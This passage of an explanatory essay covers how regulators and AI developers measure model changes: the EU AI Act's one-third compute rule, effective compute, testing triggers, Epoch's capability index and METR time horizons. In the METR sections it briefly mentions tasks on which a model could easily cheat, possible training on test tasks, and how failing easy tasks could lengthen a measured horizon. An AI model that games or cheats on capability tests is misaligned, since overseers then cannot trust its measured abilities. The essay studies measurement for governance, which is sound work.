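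### The parent model and Europe's one-third rule

All the references so far are the same for every developer, except for the snapshot of each developer's own position. The parent model is specific to each case and is used for a different purpose, which is to measure how much someone has changed a particular model.

The AI Act's recitals mention that a general-purpose model may be modified into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modifies it becomes a provider with legal duties. The Commission borrowed from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. In its view, the company takes on those duties only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third rule, which compares the modification's compute with the original model's, is an "indicative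 criterion" for such a change.

Whether a modification counts is therefore still judged case by case. In principle, a modification of 20% could count if it gave the model a dangerous new ability, and one of 40% might not if it changed very little. The guidelines contain no procedure or test scores for deciding this, so most companies will probably rely on the percentage.

The Commission gives several reasons for attaching duties to a large modification. Authorities and other companies may need to know how the model has changed. Such a modification probably also used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training data that the Act requires. And if the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification by someone else would change that risk.

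If the original model had no systemic risk, the modifier has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If it did, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk, including risk assessment.

#### When the original compute is unknown

A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute the original took. It may estimate the figure, for instance from the number of parameters and training tokens. If it cannot reasonably do so, the Commission replaces the relative limit with a fixed one. The fixed limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

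The fallback is much stricter for large models. A third of Model A's compute is 6.7×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the fixed limit. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to prefer parent models whose developers publish their compute. Developers of parent models also gain some power over the companies that build on them, because withholding their compute figure can make a modifier far more likely to have to take on a provider's duties.

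#### Who does the work

None of this applies to the original provider, or to anyone it pays to do the work, however much compute they add. The Commission's reason is that developers work in repeated and overlapping steps, such as distillation and merging, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It is just as hard to tell when another company does the work.

Sometimes it is unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually and regards control over the parameters as a potentially important factor. A customer who pays for a large amount of fine-tuning this way might therefore not count as a modifier.

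The draft treated original providers and other companies more equally. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a modification by the original provider would also have counted as a distinct new model if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model. That threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, so the limit was about 3×10^21 FLOP. Other companies faced the same limit for ordinary models, and a limit of about 3×10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. These limits were all fixed numbers, and a frontier developer's routine updates would easily have exceeded the lowest.

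The draft also had a rule for modifications that push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, so under the draft the company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final guidelines have no such rule. The addition is 22% of the original compute, which is below one third, and the original provider's model never reached 10^25. Unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway, it is unclear who would be responsible for the risks of the finished model.

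#### The rule in 2026

The one-third rule seems to have survived 2026 so far. On 1 May, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. Parliament and the member states then amended the AI Act, with effect from 27 July, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendment neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, most likely a mistake for 18 July 2025. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary, and that it may amend or withdraw them.

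### Applying the rule to Model B

If the same company made both models, B is a later version of A. If another company made B, the result depends on the counting boundary, because only the narrow count, at 30%, is below one third. The other two counts are 45% and 65%.

Since A has systemic risk, the Commission's broad definition of training compute applies. It includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, so 45% is the most likely figure and B's developer would become a provider. But the broad definition also applies to A. If A's developer had used another 7×10^25 FLOP for synthetic data, not counted in the 2×10^26, A's total would be 2.7×10^26 and the share would drop to exactly one third. B's developer would then not become a provider, because the share must be "greater than a third".

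The permitted 30% margin of error creates a similar problem. A's true total could be from 1.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning could be between 23% and 43% of it. A company in this position can't know whether it is over the limit, even if it has measured its own work perfectly.

If B's developer could not learn or estimate A's compute, the boundary would no longer matter, because the reinforcement learning alone is 18 times the fallback limit of 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

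The one-third rule favours companies that build on very large models. Someone who modifies A can use up to 6.7×10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, although a company that trained a new model from scratch with a sixth of that amount would be presumed to have a model with systemic risk. The Commission wanted to protect modifiers. A spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that a small modification should not bring all the obligations with it. That aim is sensible for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records, but less convincing for one that uses 6×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

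### Dividing a large change into small ones

A developer can also stay within any rule that compares a model with its immediate parent by making several modifications in a row, each below the limit. In the table, Model A has a total compute of 2×10^26 FLOP, and each new version's total is 30% higher than the one before.

| Version | Compute added (10^26 FLOP) | Total (10^26 FLOP) | Addition as share of immediate parent | All additions as share of A |
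|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.38 | 30% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.39 | 30% | 120% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 5.71 | 30% | 186% |
| 5 | 1.71 | 7.43 | 30% | 271% |

After five versions, total compute has grown 3.7-fold, although each version added less than one third of its immediate parent's total. Eight additions of just under one third would multiply the total almost tenfold.

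Compared with A, the change is over the limit by version 2. The second addition alone is 39% of A's compute, and the two together are 69%. But the regulator has to add the modifications together as well as always comparing them with A. Otherwise, a developer could keep adding 6×10^25 FLOP, and each addition would count as only 30% of A.

In the guidelines, the Commission refers throughout to "the original model" but does not explain which model that is when someone modifies a model that was already a modification. If version 1 did not change A significantly, it is hard to see why it should replace A as the original. But the company that makes version 2 may have received only version 1 and know nothing about A. If one company made all five versions to avoid the limit, the Commission could probably treat them as a single modification under its case-by-case test.

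A chain that nobody planned would be harder to deal with. One company fine-tunes an open model, a second company builds on the result, and a third builds on the second company's version. Each makes a modest change, but the final model may be very different from the one the original provider tested, and no company is responsible for the difference. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one, even within a single company.

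### Counting back through the parents

The remedy is to count recursively. The regulator adds the compute used for the latest modification to the compute used for the model's parent, the parent's parent, and so on.

The Commission already includes the compute from earlier stages in a model's total, so nobody can get below 10^25 FLOP by dividing a run into stages. Under the one-third rule, however, the same principle can make it easier to stay below the threshold by splitting a modification into steps, if the immediate parent counts as the original. Version 1's compute then includes A's, which makes the next permitted addition larger. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the successive modifications as well as the compute they built on.

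A rule that adds up changes across successive versions would also need to set how far back the count goes. If it always went back to the original pre-trained model, then once one version passed the limit, every later version built on it would too, including one that a student makes with a few hours of fine-tuning. The student would take on a provider's duties because of other people's work.

A better reference is the last version that someone tested thoroughly and took responsibility for. In the example, A is the first such version. With version 2, the additions reach 69% of A, so its developer has to test it, and version 2 becomes the new reference. Version 3 adds 30% to version 2 and needs no new test. Version 4 brings the additions since version 2 to 69% of version 2, so it does need one. Splitting the work into many tiny modifications would no longer avoid testing, because the developer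 would have to test each time the total had grown by a third, or four times on the way to a 3.7-fold increase.

The last tested model is therefore a useful reference. The developer knows which version it tested and can measure the compute used since then, and outside testers can confirm the date and the version. The reference stays current as long as testing continues. It suits established developers who test often, but a newcomer has no tested model and needs a fixed number for its first one. The main danger is that a developer could run a superficial test just to restart the count. If B's developer had tested an intermediate version after the first 4×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the remaining training would add only 8% to the tested version's compute. This is harmless if the test was good. How much new compute should require another test is a separate question, partly because better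 algorithms can produce more capability from the same compute.

Recursive counting takes more work than comparing a model with its parent, because every developer in the chain has to keep records and pass them on. If one record is missing, developers further down the chain can't calculate their total. Applying the Commission's fallback to them would be simple, but it would punish them for gaps they did not cause. Such gaps would be common for open models, which anyone can copy and change anonymously.

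Instead of the whole history, each developer could pass on two numbers with the model: the compute used to train the last tested version and the compute added since. The next developer would add its own compute to the second number. This would reveal nothing about how earlier developers had trained the model, though someone would still have to check that the numbers were true.

The record for a merged model needs more detail, because it has to identify any parent that the models being merged share. Suppose two companies each use 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the same open model, which took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third company merges the two versions. Adding the totals for the two versions gives 2.2×10^25 FLOP, but this counts the open model twice, and the compute actually used was 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule for merged models does not specify what to do when the models being merged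 have a common origin.

With distillation, a student model can start from random parameters and learn from B's answers, so tracing its parameters back leads to no parent. The regulator could still treat B as a parent, but would then have to decide how much of B's compute to count toward the student. A developer could get rid of a long history by training a student on its latest model, though this would require a new run and the student would usually be somewhat less capable.

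## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

A FLOP usually achieves more in a new run than in an old one, because developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods. A rule set in raw FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year, even if developers buy no more chips. Effective compute is meant to correct for this. It is the compute the reference method would have needed to match the new model's result. Dividing it by the compute the reference model used gives the increment as a multiple, K.

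Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines the term in nearly the same way. An increase of K means that a pre-trained model improves on the baseline model at relevant tasks by as much as multiplying the baseline's training compute by K would.

Suppose a new model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and is as good as a model that A's developer, using A's method, could have made with 6×10^26 FLOP. Model A used 2×10^26 FLOP, so K is 6/2 = 3. The larger training run contributes a factor of 1.5, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 2, which is the efficiency multiplier.

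### Reading the equivalent off a scaling curve

The usual estimate relies on the scaling law L(C) = E + kC^(−a), and has four steps.

1. Train models of several sizes with the reference method and fit E, k and a to their losses.
2. Measure the new model's loss, L_new, on the same held-out text.
3. Find the compute at which the fitted curve reaches that loss: C_eq = (k / (L_new − E))^(1/a).
4. Divide C_eq by the reference model's compute.

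If the reference model lies on its own curve, k cancels out and the result depends only on the two losses, the floor and the exponent:

K = ((L_ref − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

With an illustrative loss floor of 1.50 and an exponent of 0.05, a reference model with a loss of 2.00 and a new model with a loss of 1.97 give a K of (0.50/0.47)^20, or about 3.4. If the new model's loss were 1.965, K would be about 4.3. A 0.25% difference in loss therefore determines whether the model has passed a fourfold trigger. The estimate is this sensitive because quadrupling the compute removes only 6.7% of the loss above the floor.

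K also depends on the held-out text. A developer that adds a lot of code to its training data will find a larger K on code than on novels. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the dangers it was watching for, such as coding and science. It called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

### Where the estimate fails

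Step 3 often requires extrapolating the old curve, because the new model usually reaches a lower loss than any model trained with the old method. Checking the extrapolation would mean training a very large model with the outdated method, which would be expensive.

The choice of constants matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. In the example, a floor of 1.60 with an exponent of 0.0625 gives the same loss and slope at the reference model as the original pair of constants, so data from the old models might not be enough to tell which pair is right. For a new loss of 1.97, both pairs give a K of about 3.5. For a loss of 1.90, the original pair gives 87 and the alternative gives 100. For 1.80, they give about 27,000 and 66,000. Extrapolation is therefore a fairly small problem for a twofold or fourfold trigger with a recent reference, but a large one for comparing a new model with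 one from many years ago. The old method might also have stopped improving somewhere beyond the last data point, in which case no amount of compute would have been equivalent.

Some improvements appear only at large scale. Suppose a new method has the same floor as the old one but an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.05, and the two perform equally well at 10^22 FLOP. The efficiency multiplier is 1 at that size and grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 2.5 at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that tried the method only on small models would record no gain. The multiplier for a new algorithm like this one therefore has to be given for a particular size of run. A limit on compute would also hold back some algorithmic progress, because developers who could not train larger models would never get the part of the gain that depends on size.

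The method fails most seriously on post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving tasks while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or even rises. The four steps would then give a K of 1 or less. Ivanov's finding that index scores rose over time at equal pre-training loss and Epoch's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 both suggest that K misses much of the improvement. One could plot test scores instead of loss, but scores have a ceiling, and the reference method may never have produced a reasoning model with which to draw the curve.

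Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that it had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts or the software that lets a model use tools, so it measured them by the number of months that had passed.

### How fast algorithms improve

A regulator that cannot measure the multiplier for a particular model might use an average for the whole field, but estimates of that average vary widely. One is that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the compute needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year. Another is about sixfold, with an interval from 1 to 50. For "catch-up" progress, estimates range from 16 to 60 times a year.

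Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different results. An estimate based on prediction loss misses most of what post-training adds, while one based on capability tests includes it and should generally be higher. Training aimed at the skills a test covers also raises scores on that test, so some of the extra gain may not carry over to other tasks.

The second estimate's interval is wide because the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. Both improved together, in the same models, and developers rarely publish how much compute their best models used. Anyone who underestimates how much compute grew will credit the difference to algorithms. Because the interval starts at 1, it does not rule out that algorithms made no gain, although hardly anyone in the field would believe that.

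Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat another developer's result. Followers know that the result is possible, can read about the methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Distillation alone may reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. These advantages help the leader less, so estimates of 16 to 60 would exaggerate how fast the frontier is moving. They are still relevant to how soon a dangerous ability will take little compute to reproduce.

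### Multiples as triggers for testing

Two leading developers once promised to retest their models whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set that multiple at four. OpenAI's stricter *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, of December 2023, committed the company to evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the testing at every doubling and pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself only to testing at every second one. He also warned that no small team of testers could find everything that people on the internet would find after release, so the thresholds needed a margin for what testers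 missed.

How often a developer would meet these triggers depends on how fast its algorithms improve. If its compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months and quadrupling every 6.7 months. But with the interval of 1 to 50 for yearly algorithmic improvement, the time between fourfold increases could range from three months to a year.

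Anthropic's first policy also required new tests after three months of improvements from post-training. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months and kept the fourfold multiple. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The October 2024 revision also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger thresholds, because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

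Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic would compare each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so small increases would add up. If the new model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated, a new comprehensive assessment was due, ideally within about a month. The executive responsible for the policy could also order one at any time. If a model had come out just below a danger threshold, that executive could allow less than a fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were ready.

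### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A fourfold trigger can miss a large gain in capability. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model is given the code of an open-source project and has to fix a bug or add a feature from a description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, solved 64% of these problems, compared with 38% for the earlier Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic nevertheless announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the fourfold threshold at which the company would run its full evaluation protocol.

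One critic called the result nearly a doubling on a test that seemed unusually realistic, though the share of solved problems rose by about two thirds and the share of failures fell by about two fifths. He thought the threshold might be too high and suggested that Anthropic should at least make predictions that could turn out wrong. Under his proposal, if a model's score on a dangerous-capability test was 10% or more above what the company's main metric had predicted, Anthropic would have to reconsider both the metric and the threshold. Another critic found it wild that a model could improve so much on a test relevant to autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, without triggering a mandatory evaluation. Neither critic knew whether Anthropic had predicted the score in advance.

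Another objection concerned the balance between a model's size and its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers often "overtrain" a smaller model on more data than this ratio suggests, because it is cheaper to run. The critic's example has three successive models, the first with N parameters.

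| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 20N | 120N² | Starting point |
| 2 (overtrained) | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | About the same as model 1 |
| 3 | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | Much better |

Each model uses three times the compute of the one before, so neither step reaches a factor of four. But all of the improvement comes in the second step, and it is as large as one would expect from nine times the compute.

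Someone answered that this confuses compute with effective compute. Models 1 and 2 perform equally well, so they have the same effective compute, and the step from 2 to 3 counts as ninefold. The critic replied that people often calculate effective compute differently, by measuring a multiplier for a new model design on optimally trained models and multiplying the raw FLOP by it, which makes each step threefold.

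Anthropic's 2025 definition refers to performance, which favours the answer over the objection. Using the last fully assessed model as the reference also closes most of the loophole. If that was model 1, model 3 is nine times ahead of it by either method. The loophole remains only if Anthropic multiplies raw FLOP and assessed model 2 before model 3, for instance because six months had passed.

Overtraining does not explain Sonnet's coding score either. The critic suspected from Sonnet's lower price that it was more overtrained than Opus. If so, a raw compute count would have overstated Sonnet's lead, and Sonnet still fell short of a fourfold increase. More likely, much of the gain came from post-training or from training aimed at code, which a general measure of pre-training would barely reflect. In that case, Anthropic's statement could have been accurate, but outsiders could not check it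 because they had seen no detailed account of how the company measured effective compute.

The case therefore reflects worse on the trigger than on Anthropic. The policy was meant to track coding ability, among other things. In the 2025 version, being able to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours is a warning sign for automated AI research. A trigger that can remain unmet while the share of solved coding problems rises from 38% to 64% is a poor guide to when such a test is due. Anthropic did not tighten the trigger afterwards, and the October 2024 revision doubled the time allowed for the improvements that effective compute leaves out.

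### What replaced the multiples

Neither company still uses a multiple of compute for this purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends the capability frontier (even if only staff use it), and any major change in how an existing model is deployed. It also covers small updates and distilled models if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. An internal group of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases.

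All covered models go through automated tests with thresholds set in advance, and the group can ask for slower and more expensive studies by experts. OpenAI does not mention removing the twofold trigger in the framework's change log, but it says in the introduction that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training, so it needs tests it can repeat quickly. This is a good reason to stop relying on compute. If the automated tests are cheap enough to run on every important model, OpenAI can use the results to decide when expert studies are needed, without estimating effective compute.

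However, the change weakened the commitment to test during training. The 2023 promise applied at every doubling, whether or not OpenAI intended to release the model. The 2025 framework requires an earlier test only if the company's own forecasts and threat models indicate that the model could cause severe harm before release.

OpenAI still used this framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A new version may come soon, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing one. Compute thresholds remain in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law. These thresholds are the fixed numbers set in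 those laws, and they do not measure how far a model has advanced since its last test.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. The changelog gives no reason for abandoning the fourfold multiple and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning behind the rewrite. The policy still uses the term "effective scaleup", but only in an example explaining the threshold for accelerated research.

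"Significantly more capable" could cover a case like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic can take account of a jump on a coding test whatever caused it. But Anthropic also makes the decision, and its own release might be delayed as a result. The earlier fourfold threshold was at least numerical, although outsiders who knew neither the curve nor the model's place on it could do little with it. For a regulator, the six-month interval is probably the more useful part of the new policy, because anyone can check whether that time has passed.

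### Model B with three multipliers

In the invented case, the middle counting boundary gives Model B 9×10^25 FLOP of new compute, on top of the 2×10^26 it inherited from A. Most of this went into reinforcement learning, so B's loss would say little about its value, and someone has to assume a multiplier m. If each new FLOP is worth m of A's,

K = 1 + m × (new compute / A's compute)

The table applies this to all three boundaries from the section on counting.

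| New compute | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 6×10^25 FLOP | 1.30 | 1.90 | 4.00 |
| Middle: 9×10^25 FLOP | 1.45 | 2.35 | 5.50 |
| Wide: 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 1.65 | 2.95 | 7.50 |

Under the middle boundary, B meets neither trigger if the multiplier m is 1. If m is 3, B meets OpenAI's old twofold trigger, for which m must be at least about 2.2. If m is 10, B also meets Anthropic's fourfold trigger, for which m must be at least about 6.7. All three multipliers are defensible for reinforcement learning, so B's developer could choose whether to test by choosing m. The counting boundary can also matter, since B falls just short of a doubling under the narrow boundary when m is 3.

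The yearly averages would not settle the matter. Over the four months between A and B, a threefold yearly gain gives a multiplier of 1.4, a sixfold gain 1.8, and a sixtyfold gain 3.9. B would pass the twofold trigger only if algorithms improved by more than about elevenfold a year, which is above both central estimates and below the whole catch-up range. None of these rates would bring B to fourfold. An average for the field is also weak evidence about one stage of reinforcement learning at one company.

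Read literally, Anthropic's 2025 definition doesn't require a choice of m, because it compares pre-trained models, and B's pre-trained model is A. The increase is therefore a factor of exactly 1, however much reinforcement learning followed. Only the time elapsed could have required a new assessment. B arrived after four months, which was past the three-month limit in Anthropic's first policy but within the six-month limit that replaced it.

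## Measuring the change with capability tests

Capability tests can detect the gains from reinforcement learning that Anthropic's old definition of effective compute left out. On the capability index, Model A scores 155 and Model B scores 160. But measuring an increment requires a test that can be given to both models and whose scores still mean the same thing when the next model comes out, and few tests last that long.

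### Why a single test wears out

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It can measure progress only while models get some of the tasks right and some wrong. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GSM8K left little room for improvement, and OTIS Mock AIME was still too hard. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 7%, o1 (December 2024) 73% and GPT-5 (August 2025) 91%. No later model can beat GPT-5 by more than nine percentage points, so the test went from too hard to nearly useless for measuring further progress in the fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

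Once a test is public, its questions can also end up in training data, and a developer can train for it on purpose. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others.

Tests also contain mistakes. When METR (2026) revised its collection of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. It also added 73 tasks. Scores from before and after such a revision come from different tests, which matters when comparing them.

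Switching to a harder test each time doesn't help, because the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Epoch AI and METR have each found a way to put tests of very different difficulty on one scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

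score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point, and it is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

The table applies the formula to Models A and B on four invented benchmarks.

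| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A (155) | Model B (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 0.2 | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 157.5 | 0.2 | 38% | 62% |
| Medium, with tasks of similar difficulty | 157.5 | 0.4 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 175 | 0.2 | 2% | 5% |

The same five-point difference changes the score by 3 percentage points on the easy and hard tests and by 46 on the steep one. Someone who saw only the easy test would call B a minor update.

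Real scores behave much the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index, and Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning scores 140.6. Between these two models, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 69%, while the score on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, rose only from 1% to 7%. From Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, which scores 150 on the index, both test scores rose by 18 percentage points.

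#### Linking old and new models

Ho and colleagues estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from the scores, since neither is known in advance. This is possible because the tests overlap, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same one. Suppose an old model scores 50% on one benchmark and a middle model scores 73%. With a slope of 0.2, the middle model is five points ahead in ability. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 50%, so the new model is five points ahead of the middle one and ten points ahead of the old one.

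In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the computer searches for the combination of values that best fits all the scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the index has no built-in assumption about how fast models improve.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that it may revisit these two anchors.

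#### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same index score can perform quite differently on individual tests. Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 mini both scored about 140 on the index, but one scored 60% on OTIS Mock AIME and the other 78%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A developer that improved a single dangerous skill might therefore gain very little on the general index. Epoch also publishes a cybersecurity index, which includes many tests that the general one leaves out and would be more useful to a regulator worried about hacking.

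The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count twice. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model has failed them. Those benchmarks matter most for a new frontier model, so its first score is likely to be among the least certain.

### METR's time horizon

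METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

The formula, as METR (2026) gives it, uses the same S-shaped curve:

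p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The logarithm of h is the ability term and the logarithm of t is the difficulty term. For illustration, if β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t).

| Task length for a person | Horizon of 4 hours | Horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
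| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR hires start with no background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and perhaps an experienced one less.

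METR's method has an advantage over Epoch's as a reference because adding a new model doesn't change other models' scores. METR fits each model's curve separately and bases task difficulty on how long the tasks take humans. Epoch fits all models and tests together, so old scores can shift whenever it adds a model or a test.

### Points and doublings

An increase in capability is a difference in points on Epoch's index and a ratio, usually given in doublings, on METR's time-horizon scale. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling. Ho and colleagues fitted a relation to models measured both ways and found about 4.5 points per doubling. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so it is good for comparing groups of models but leaves a fair amount of error for any single model.

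By this conversion, Model B can do tasks about twice as long as Model A. That is easier to explain to a legislator than a five-point difference. But some doublings matter more than others. Going from two minutes to four changes little, while going from one day to two might let a model finish an attack it couldn't finish before.

Converting between the scales is riskier at the frontier, where few models have been measured on both. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took a gain of about eight points, read by eye from a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index, and converted it into 2.9 doublings and a horizon of 87 hours. Epoch's rule of thumb would give 1.6 doublings and 36 hours, although Anthropic's scores include internal tests and are not directly comparable with Epoch's. When METR added the model to its chart on 8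 May, it gave a horizon of at least 16 hours and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so its measurement could not show which estimate was closer.

### When the reference moves

OpenAI's o1 scored 140.7 or 140.8, depending on the setting, in an early edition of Epoch's index, and 142.3 and 142.7 in two later editions, although the model had not changed. The two later scores are close, but a shift of two points is 40% of the gap between Models A and B. An official who took A's score from an old edition and B's from a new one could get the increment badly wrong.

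METR's revision of January 2026 had a larger effect. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's lead over that version of GPT-4 grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and they probably are, but under a rule that allowed five doublings over GPT-4, the revision would have moved GPT-5 from within the limit to over it.

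#### Too few long tasks

Most of METR's uncertainty comes from which tasks are in its set. The January set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. According to METR's own analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 16 hours could take a person four.

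Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in this set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered the estimate by almost three quarters of a doubling, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this is because Opus 4.6 is good at the kind of optimisation problem that four of the public tasks involve. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

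The measured horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it drops below 50% at a longer task length, and a model could get a longer horizon by failing some easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

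Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to using a 50% success rate, because a tool that fails half the time is not reliable. When measuring a change in capability, the choice of success rate would not matter if the 50% and 80% time horizons grew at the same pace, but recently they may not have. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noted that Opus 4.6 was well ahead on the 50% chart but roughly on the existing trend line at 80%. METR can't simply move to 99%, because that would require many more very short tasks, and any broken tasks would heavily affect the result.

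#### Tidy tasks and messy ones

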